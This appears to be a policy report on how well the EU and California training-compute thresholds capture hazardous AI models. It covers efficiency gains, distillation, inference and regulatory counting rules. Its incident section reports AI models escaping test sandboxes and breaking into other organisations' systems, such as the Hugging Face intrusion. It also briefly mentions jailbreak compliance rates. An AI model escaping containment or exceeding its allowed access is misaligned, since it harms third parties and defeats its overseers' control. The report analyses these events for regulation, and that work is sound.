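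A shortage of training compute could hold progress back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only for developers with enough training compute to use them. In that case, a burst of AI-led research would mostly help the companies with the largest clusters. But AI systems improving themselves on a fixed amount of compute might develop algorithms that get more and more out of small training runs, and a threshold would then soon miss capable models.

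A limit on the size of training runs would not prevent most research into better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pre-training. About half needed no more compute to develop than OpenAI had used to train GPT-2. These figures cover only published experiments, so the total compute, including failed attempts, was higher. Still, a regulator who watches only the largest training runs will miss much of the work that lets smaller runs produce more capable models.

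### Growth in training compute

Developers are using more compute even as the compute needed for a fixed capability falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth at about fivefold a year for the models that use the most compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold growth a year. Ho observes that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute did not grow much, so growth in compute may have slowed recently.

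*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) roughly estimates that the largest training runs of 2026 use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is three times the American threshold of 10^26 and 30 times the European threshold of 10^25. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a developer who is L years behind the leaders in compute uses 3 × 10^26 / 5^L FLOP. The American threshold therefore covers developers less than about 0.7 years behind, and the European threshold covers those less than about 2.1 years behind. Each further year of growth adds a year to both limits, so by the end of 2028 they would be about 2.7 and 4.1 years.

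The number of models above a threshold then depends on how many developers are following the leaders. In an invented example, developers release ten models a year for each order of magnitude below the largest run, spread evenly:

| Year | Largest run | New models above 10^26 | New models above 10^25 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 × 10^26 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
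| 2027 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 12 | 22 | 10 |
| 2028 | 7.5 × 10^27 | 19 | 29 | 10 |

In the example, 36 models cross the American threshold over the three years and 66 cross the European one. A threshold that moved with the largest training run would cover the same number each year. The real counts depend on how many companies can afford such runs and how many models each releases, so the example shows only the direction of change.

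Cheaper hardware increases the number of models above the threshold because more developers can afford to train them, though it doesn't change the number of FLOP in a given training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computation a dollar buys rises about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, this cuts the price of a fixed capability by a factor of 3.9 a year. A capability that takes a $100 million training run today could then cost about $1.7 million in three years and use a twenty-seventh of the compute.

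### More developers catch up, and the leaders move on

According to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2024), these savings let more developers reach any given capability and let the leaders build more capable models. Suppose developers A, B and C always train with 2 × 10^26, 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and efficiency improves tenfold a year. *Effective compute* is the compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the original methods.

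| Year | FLOP needed for A's original capability | Who can reach it | A's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^26 | A | 2 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 2 × 10^25 | A and B | 2 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 2 × 10^24 | A, B and C | 2 × 10^28 |

After two years, all three developers can train a model with A's original capability, but only A is above the American threshold. If that capability is dangerous, a law that uses this threshold doesn't cover the models from B and C. But A still has a hundred times as much effective compute as C, so a regulator who worries mainly about abilities that no model has had before will still find them in models above the threshold.

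The delay between the leaders and other developers also gives regulators time to prepare. If a capability first appears in a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed to reproduce it falls tenfold a year, that compute would drop below the American threshold after about six months and the European one after about 18 months. At a threefold rate, it would take one year and just over three years. If tests of the leaders' models reveal a dangerous skill, regulators have roughly that long before developers the law doesn't cover can reproduce it.

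### Fixed hazards and moving ones

Some hazards depend on an absolute level of capability. A model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon remains just as dangerous when newer models can do more. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, applies this reasoning to a much stricter policy, an international ban on training above a compute threshold. If developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below the threshold, governments must lower the threshold. Barnett warns that if progress continues until a single consumer chip is enough to train such a model, controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

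Other hazards depend on the defenses in place. Once maintainers have used better models to fix the software flaws that an older model can find, the older model is much less dangerous, although its capability and training compute have not changed.

The drift formula can cover both cases. Let d be the factor by which the effective compute needed to be hazardous rises each year. Then:

compute at which models become hazardous after t years = C × (d / a)^t

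For an absolute hazard, d is 1 and the formula is the same as before. If defences improve, d is greater than 1. If a model is hazardous only when it is close to the frontier, d is the growth in the leaders' effective compute. With a sixfold gain in efficiency and a fivefold increase in training compute each year, that is 6 × 5 = 30. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the results after three years are:

| What makes a model hazardous | d | FLOP at which hazard begins | Error from a threshold fixed at 10^26 |
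|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed capability | 1 | 4.6 × 10^23 | Misses hazardous models across more than two orders of magnitude |
| A capability that defences partly offset | 3 | 1.25 × 10^25 | Misses hazardous models across almost one order of magnitude |
| A capability that defences match | 6 | 10^26 | No error from drift |
| Closeness to the frontier | 30 | 1.25 × 10^28 | Raises false alarms across about two orders of magnitude |

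The value of d probably differs between the harms that a single law names. Chan and colleagues argue that in mostly digital fields such as cybersecurity, attacks and defences could both advance at the speed of AI and so keep pace with each other. In biology, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines alike, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. This suggests that d is close to 1 for biological weapons and higher for cyberattacks.

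The American state laws cover both harms with one threshold. A few years from now, 10^26 FLOP could miss many of the models that help with biological weapons and still cover models whose hacking skills are no longer a threat. No single adjustment would correct both errors. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. That would exempt some models whose hacking skills have been overtaken by defences, but it would also exempt more models whose knowledge of biology remains dangerous.

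## How do post-training, distillation and inference affect the compute count?

Post-training, distillation and inference can each raise a model's capability out of proportion to what they add to its compute count. Reinforcement learning after pre-training has at times improved models far more per operation than pre-training did. Distillation gives a model abilities that were developed using compute from another model's training. Extra computation at *inference*, when people use the model, can improve its answers without adding to the count. Unlike farmers with index insurance, developers control the index they are measured by, so a threshold may change how they train their models.

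### Reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the first model more likely to repeat what worked. In late 2024 developers began using new versions of this method to train *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer.

The first reasoning models performed much better than earlier models after little extra training. In a 2025 article with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had probably built on it. o1 scored 77 percent on a set of hard science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o, and 95 percent on difficult mathematics problems, compared with 50 percent. The extra training probably took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. However, o1 also used more compute on each answer,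 so the extra training does not explain the whole improvement.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10 percent on a mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71 percent after 8,000 steps, which took a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. At the rate Mertens and colleagues found for a test of general knowledge, a fifth more compute would raise a score of 10 percent to only about 10.6 percent. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but the gap is very large.

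Reinforcement learning needs a way to grade attempts, and attempts at mathematics and software problems are easier to grade than laboratory work. A compute count may therefore understate a model's hacking skills more than its ability to help with biology.

These figures describe early reasoning models. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. There does not seem to be a public figure for reasoning training's share in the leading models of 2026.

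As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training compute, increasing it raises the total more. Tripling reinforcement learning compute adds only 18 percent to the total if it starts at a tenth of pre-training compute, but doubles the total if it starts equal to pre-training compute. The count may have been least informative in the first years of reasoning models, when a small amount of extra training made a large difference to capability.

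### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and GPT-5 that August. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train, although it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Every earlier GPT model had taken more compute than the one before it.

Epoch AI estimated that new post-training methods could cut the pre-training needed for a given performance by a factor of about ten. In its illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with only $20 million of pre-training and the same spending on post-training. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

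OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, it did not because this would have taken more experiments and more post-training data than OpenAI had, and competitors were pressing it to release something soon. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, who believes OpenAI was disappointed that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Transformer relies on Epoch AI for the compute comparison, so it does not independently confirm the estimate.

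A regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have put GPT-4.5 first. The reversal may have been temporary. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to take more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not keep growing so fast from such a small base.

The comparison also covers only the final training run of each model. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025.

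### Distillation

In *distillation*, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher can supply the probability of every token that might come next, so the student learns more from each example than it would from ordinary text, which shows only the token that did. The developer can also train the student on text the teacher wrote. The UK government's *AI Insights Model Distillation* describes a version in which the student learns from the teacher's written reasoning as well as its final answers.

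An early example of distillation was DistilBERT, a smaller copy of the language model BERT. According to Epoch AI's article with Google DeepMind staff, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities and took 3 percent as much compute to train. That average does not show whether every skill was passed on equally well, which matters if a law covers only a few skills. Large developers now use distillation routinely. Meta, for instance, trained the smaller Llama 4 models with help from the much larger Behemoth.

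A student model's capability depends on the compute used to train it, to generate its training examples with the teacher, and to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and processes 5 trillion tokens for a student with 100 billion parameters. The teacher only runs forward passes, which take 2 FLOP per parameter per token, while training the student takes the usual 6.

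| What the count includes | Student's total |
|---|---|
| The student's training | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The student's training and the teacher's outputs | 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

Only the last total exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the student has learned a dangerous skill, the threshold will miss it when the count leaves out the teacher's training. But always including that training would cause many false alarms, because every student would have a higher total than its teacher, even a student that can do very little and is small enough to run on a phone. Neither total measures how much the student learned.

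### Inference

A developer or user can also improve a model's results after training by letting it reason for longer, try a problem many times, or use tools such as a web browser.

Suppose a model finds a working solution to a programming problem in 10 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. If the model has 100 billion parameters and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, the 20 attempts take about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, less than a 200-millionth of the 9 × 10^24 FLOP that training it might take. Repeated attempts help only if somebody can recognise the successful one, so this method again suits software better than laboratory work.

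Tools can have a similar effect. Epoch AI's article gives the example of Claude Code, which connects Anthropic's Claude model to databases and other software and makes it much better at programming without further training. The article also found that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without.

A model therefore doesn't have one fixed level of capability for a regulator to compare with its training compute. Evaluators might label the model described above as harmless if they allow it one attempt, but as hazardous if they allow 20. Anyone estimating a threshold's miss rate should state how much inference and which tools the evaluators allowed.

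The amount of inference that people can run is also rising. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

### What the EU and California count

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. *California SB 53* (2025) has a shorter rule, which counts compute from the original training run and from later modifications such as reinforcement learning.

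| Use of compute | In the EU's count? | In California's count? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning by the developer | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private training data with a model | Yes, including data the developer discards | No specific rule |
| Training a *reward model*, which grades attempts in reinforcement learning | No | Unclear |
| Training a teacher model | No | No specific rule |
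| Experiments that only teach researchers something | No | No specific rule |
| Answering users' requests | No specific rule | No specific rule |

The two laws treat reinforcement learning similarly, but both leave some doubt about reward models. California's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning could include the compute used to train a reward model. The EU excludes that compute, but its guidelines do not specify whether running the reward model to grade attempts counts. It probably does under the general rule, because the grades affect what the main model learns.

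For distillation, the EU's count should include the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs if those outputs are not public. The guidelines exempt public data because a developer may be unable to tell which of it came from a model. The European Commission treats every version that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model. It is less clear whether this covers a small model that a company distils from its own large one, or whether the student counts as a new model with a much lower total.

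The single-model rule also affects reinforcement learning. If a provider pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses 2 × 10^24 on each of two rounds of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 in the second round, even if the provider sells each version under a new name. But the rule can also delay the duties, because models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission accepts that this extra time may cover a new release built on an old pre-training run.

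Leaving out experiments removes a large amount of compute from the count. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving users. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* argues for counting everything a developer spends on a project, because a narrow count creates loopholes. But one experiment may improve several later models, so a regulator would have to decide how to divide its compute among them.

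Inference is the largest omission. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's threshold, President Biden's revoked order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none attaches a duty to inference. SB 53 does not include inference either. The EU can partly make up for this through designation, because the Commission may consider a model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether a model below 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk.

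Some computation is hard to classify as either training or inference. For example, a provider might train a model on its private conversations with users. Generating the model's replies took compute, but the guidelines do not settle whether this counts as generating training data.

### The EU's one-third rule

Companies often modify models that others have trained. Under the EU guidelines, the modifying company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP.

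If a company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. When the original has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, so the new provider takes on the heavier duties.

The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. The same modification could therefore fall above or below a fixed number of FLOP depending on the model's size. But the early reasoning models suggest that a third is too high to catch every large change in capability. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took a fifth of its base model's pre-training compute, and o1's extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's.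 Either modification would have fallen below the threshold if a different company had made it.

The one-third threshold is only a guide, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that what counts as a significant change is still decided case by case. If a model has systemic risk, its original provider also has to assess risks throughout the model's life. According to the guidelines, the provider cannot foresee the effects of modifications above one-third, which implies that it should consider smaller ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold was set high so that most companies can adapt models without becoming providers. The Commission expects few modifications to reach it at present, but more as companies use more compute to modify models.

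SB 53 has no equivalent fraction. If a company adds 10^24 operations to another company's model that took 2 × 10^26 to train, the result is a frontier model. The law defines a frontier developer partly by how much computing power "the person has used", so it is unclear whether the company that modified the model is one. Large developers must also explain how they decide when a modified model needs new disclosures, which leaves the choice of test largely to them.

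### Efficiency and avoidance

Using less training compute saves developers money, and smaller models are also faster and cheaper to run. Developers who cut compute for these reasons are simply being efficient. A developer is avoiding the threshold if it would have used more compute without it.

OpenAI seems to have been seeking efficiency with GPT-5 rather than avoiding regulation. Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's choice to competition and technical limits, and no American compute threshold was in force when the model came out. The EU's duties began that same month, so the timing doesn't rule out a wish to avoid them, but the commercial reasons seem enough to explain the choice.

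A hazardous model can fall below the threshold because its developer has become more efficient or because the developer is avoiding the duties that apply above it. These cases call for different responses. If developers are only becoming more efficient, a lower threshold will cover their models again. If they are avoiding the duties, some will find ways to stay below the new threshold too.

Developers who would otherwise be just above a threshold should have the strongest incentive to avoid it. At the rate Mertens and colleagues found, a developer who planned to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP but stopped at 10^25 would lose less than one percentage point on a test where the larger model scored 50 percent. Even modest compliance costs might outweigh that loss. A developer who had planned to use 3 × 10^25 would lose about nine points, which could matter a great deal in a competitive market. The companies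 with the largest training runs would give up most of their lead by staying below the European threshold.

It is still unknown whether models cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, as they should if threshold avoidance is common, and the EU's reporting rules make it hard to find out. Providers must give the Commission a compute figure when they notify it of a model above 10^25 FLOP, but they do not have to notify it of models below that threshold. The Commission may therefore have no figures for models just below the threshold, where a cluster would appear.

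Outside estimates are too imprecise to fill this gap. A factor-of-two error could move a model from well above the threshold to well below it. The guidelines allow even providers' own figures to be off by up to 30 percent, so a provider could honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total is anywhere between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25.

With better data, a regulator could compare models from before and after the law took effect to help distinguish efficiency gains from avoidance. Efficiency gains should reduce the compute used for models of many sizes, including those far from any legal threshold. Avoidance should mainly change compute counts near the threshold, and only among developers who would otherwise have had to comply.

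## What have the thresholds in force missed or caught needlessly?

No public case yet shows a compute threshold, by itself, missing a model that could cause the harm its law names. The best-known failure of California's law came from its definition of a reportable incident. The strongest evidence against the 10^26 threshold is Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure that most of the models it released that year fell below the threshold. Cases of a threshold needlessly catching a harmless model are harder to find, partly because nobody reports on such a model when its developer files the paperwork.

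### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

OpenAI did not have to report this under SB 53. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That threshold is separate from the compute threshold, and several conditions could have kept the incident out:

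| Condition in SB 53 | Did the incident meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model took more than 10^26 operations to train | Unknown, because OpenAI has not published the figures |
| The developer has revenue above $500 million | Yes, although every frontier developer has to report incidents, whatever its revenue |
| The incident caused death, injury or catastrophic damage | No |
| Or the model deceived its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception | Doubtful |

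The third condition seems to have been decisive. The statute, which AGORA reproduces, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing in August, summarises the reporting duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Its long account of the break-in describes nothing close to that level of harm.

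The fourth kind of incident requires no injury, only that a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is open to argument, because the exclusion is for tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking skill and had not asked its models to leave the test environment. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the incident would qualify only if the models had deceived OpenAI, not just escaped.

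Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has given a different explanation. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He could be right that the models were below the threshold, but a lower one would not have made the incident reportable, because the harm condition would still have excluded it.

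SB 53 names cyberattacks and loss of control among the dangers it covers, but it requires a report only when the damage is enormous or somebody is hurt. This works like a large deductible in insurance. If a policy covers hail but pays only for losses above $5,000, a farmer who loses $3,000 gets nothing, however accurate the index is.

The reporting rule failed here by its own stated purpose. In the bill's findings, as AGORA reproduces them, the legislature wrote that timely reporting lets the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. Models that break into another company's servers without being instructed to fit that description well. If the purpose were only to record catastrophes, the law would have given the correct result, because none happened.

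The same failure will recur, because a break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion always falls outside the definition's first three categories. Regulators can estimate that error from the definition, without a sample of incidents. According to the California Assembly, Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

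California's own review points to the same fault. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It recommends wider incident reporting, among other changes, but none of its three listed proposals would change the 10^26 threshold.

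*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI had asked for SB 53 to require monitoring while developers train and evaluate models, and stronger security throughout development. OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, pointed out that smaller competitors may find such safeguards harder to afford, so the request may also serve OpenAI's commercial interests. The request would change when the duties begin but not which models they cover. If California added monitoring to the law and kept its definition of a frontier model, a developer testing a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would still have no duty to monitor it.

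LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in November, outside SB 53, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack. A lawsuit may deter other companies, but it starts after the damage, whereas SB 53 was supposed to give the state an earlier warning.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED soon after the incident that he still considered the new law strong. By September, Pho was reporting that Wiener thought Newsom should have signed SB 1047. Since the two bills had similar compute thresholds, that disagreement too is mostly about what the law requires of developers.

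### Claude models below 10^26

McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that some took much less. He also said that outsiders generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used.

McCandlish did not name the models, give a figure for any individual model or publish the counting method, so the disclosure lacks most of what a regulator would need. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. If so, it is broadly comparable with California's count, which also includes them.

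Other choices about what compute to count could still move a model across the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, speculates that one of the Opus models, Anthropic's second-largest line, may have learned partly from the larger Mythos. Neither California's statute nor McCandlish's statement settles whether such a model's total should include the compute used to train the model it learned from.

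"Most" also allows for exceptions, which are probably the largest models. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, which share one underlying model, being above 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He guesses that several earlier Opus models were below it. He is an outsider inferring this from prices, hardware and published training curves, so his estimates cannot establish which models the law covers.

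Nesov's earlier estimates show how unreliable such inferences can be. He had put the initial training of the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the American threshold. After the disclosure, he considered a figure about four times lower, 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. A researcher who had used the first estimate to measure the threshold's accuracy would have counted these models as covered when they may not have been.

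Part of the difficulty is that chips can work with numbers of different precision. Nesov's first estimate assumed 8-bit arithmetic, in which a chip performs more operations per second than in 16-bit arithmetic, but he now thinks Anthropic may have used 16-bit. Because the state laws count operations without adjusting for precision, two companies that run the same chips for the same number of days can report different totals.

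The disclosure weakens the case for 10^26 FLOP as a first filter. If the largest runs of 2026 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, some frontier models used less than a third of that, which puts them below the threshold. The filter would still work if the most dangerous abilities appeared first in Mythos and only later in smaller models. The California Assembly gives some support for this order, crediting Mythos Preview with finding previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

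Counting one of these models as a miss would also require evidence that it was hazardous in the sense of the state laws, not just at the frontier of general capability. The three break-ins that Anthropic found are evidence about hacking skill, but they don't show an ability to cause catastrophic damage. If the models involved were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, they would be the best available candidates for a miss.

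Europe's threshold of 10^25 probably covers some of these models that fall below the American threshold of 10^26. According to 凤凰网, McCandlish expected a threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic has recommended since June, to cover more Claude models and to affect Anthropic more than most developers. A model that took "much less" than 10^26 could still fall below both thresholds.

### When the law covers the developer but not the model

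Some of SB 53's duties apply to a company as a whole, so the state has some oversight of a covered developer's smaller models. According to LexBlog, anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or started to, is a frontier developer. If Anthropic's largest models are above that threshold, the company has to publish a safety framework and protect employees who report violations.

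It also has to send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. This duty applies even without an accident, so the state could learn of a danger before anyone is hurt. However, the summaries are confidential and contain the developer's own assessment.

The gap is wider for individual models. SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports only for frontier models, so a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations needs neither, even if Anthropic is covered because of Mythos. The company may use the same tests and safeguards for all its models, but doing so for the smaller ones is voluntary.

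Covering the developer therefore narrows the gap only for companies with at least one model above the threshold. The state knows who these companies are, can read their frameworks, and can question them if something goes wrong. Even for these companies, the gap narrows much less for any particular model below the threshold.

### DeepSeek and other open-weight models

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, appears to have been in that last position. Its December 2024 technical report for DeepSeek-V3 lists 37 billion parameters in use for each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The usual formula puts the training compute at 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero added about a fifth, for a total of roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 40 percent of the European threshold and 4 percent of the American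 one.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested later versions of these models in September 2025. These versions had extra training, but they would have reached 10^25 only if it had more than doubled their total training compute. The center found that DeepSeek's best model trailed the best American ones on almost every test. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. The center also found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

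The alarming 94 percent figure measures the models' safeguards rather than their skill. A model that readily gives bad advice on building a weapon is less dangerous than one that could give good advice. Safeguards also matter less once a model's weights are public. The weaker hacking results are more relevant to whether the thresholds missed dangerous models, and they suggest that the state thresholds would have correctly excluded these models in 2025.

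The answer for the EU is less clear, because a model with millions of users and easily bypassed safeguards could pose a systemic risk without being the best at hacking. The Commission could designate such a model even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP.

These results are more than a year old, and both the leading models and those behind them have advanced since. A finding that DeepSeek's models lagged in 2025 is not evidence that the open-weight models of 2026 are harmless. If a later open-weight model trained with less than 10^26 operations proves hazardous, its developer will have no duties under California's law unless it has also trained a model above that threshold. The state also could not recall the weights once people had downloaded them.

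### Observed false alarms

DeepSeek-V3 makes a useful comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released five months earlier, in July 2024. Meta trained 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did better on both broad knowledge and hard science questions:

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
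|---|---|---|
| Estimated training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Position relative to the EU threshold | Above | Below |
| Score on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge | 73% | 76% |
| Score on hard science questions | 51% | 59% |

The EU's threshold triggers a presumption of systemic risk for Llama but not for DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model trained with about an eleventh of the compute. If hazard rises with general capability, then either Llama is a false alarm or DeepSeek-V3 is a miss, whatever level of capability counts as hazardous.

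Five months of algorithmic progress explains part of the difference. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, five months would account for a factor of about 2.6. The two models, which are nearly equal in ability, would still differ in compute by a factor of more than four, well within the spread that Mertens and colleagues found among models of the same period.

The false alarm has so far placed little burden on Meta under the AI Act. Llama 3.1 is old enough to qualify for the extended compliance deadline of August 2027, when it will be three years old.

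For the American threshold, the nearest candidate is GPT-4.5. OpenAI has never published its training compute, but outside estimates put it among the largest models of early 2025. New evidence about how it compared with smaller models came from Anthropic in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pre-training loss and discussed whether companies could use loss to limit how fast they advance. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives some of the figures alongside each model's score on a capability index:

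| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of the other models, as expected from a very large pre-training run, but it scored 12 points below o3. Kaplan explains that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The same pattern appears within one company. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

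A model can score below o3 and still be hazardous, so the index alone does not show that GPT-4.5 was a false alarm. Stronger evidence comes from OpenAI's own safety assessment, which rated the model a medium risk for help with chemical and biological weapons and a low risk for hacking and for acting autonomously. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed the release of models rated medium or below. Judging by those ratings, a threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered a model that could not contribute to the harms in the state laws. In practice, the threshold did not cover GPT-4.5 because OpenAI released it almost a year before SB 53 took effect.

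### From cases to a miss rate

The public cases rarely show both a model's compute and whether it is hazardous, so they are a poor basis for a miss rate:

| Models | Compute | Evidence of hazard for the state laws |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face incident | Unpublished | Strong evidence of hacking skill, but no catastrophic damage |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10^26 | Not matched to particular models |
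| DeepSeek's models of 2025 | Well below 10^26 | Government tests placed them behind American models |
| GPT-4.5 | Probably above 10^26 | The developer's own ratings suggest none |

McCandlish's statement is compatible with almost any miss rate, although it sounds as if it implies a high one. Suppose Anthropic released ten models in the year and six were below 10^26. If only the four models above that threshold were hazardous, the miss rate for Anthropic's models would be zero. If two of the smaller models were also hazardous, it would be two in six, or 33 percent. If all ten were hazardous, it would be 60 percent.

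Anthropic is also not representative of the industry. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains models more efficiently than its competitors, although he has no access to their figures. If he is right, a larger share of Anthropic's models than of its competitors' will fall below any given compute threshold, and a miss rate based on Anthropic's models would overstate the rate for developers as a whole.

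The known incidents are an even less representative sample. When KQED reported on the Hugging Face case, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a model's escape from a test environment, and no law required the others to disclose any escapes publicly. The number of disclosed incidents therefore depends on how open developers are as well as how dangerous their models are, and a developer that doesn't disclose its incidents looks safer than it is.

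Even with a confirmed miss, we would know little about the miss rate. If evaluators proved that one model below 10^26 was hazardous, and had tested no others, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate would run from 2.5 to 100 percent. They would know that the threshold doesn't catch every hazardous model, but not whether it misses them occasionally or usually.

Anthropic could improve on this without new tests. It knows which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems in the three incidents, and how much compute it used to train each one. Publishing those figures would show whether any of the models was below the American threshold.

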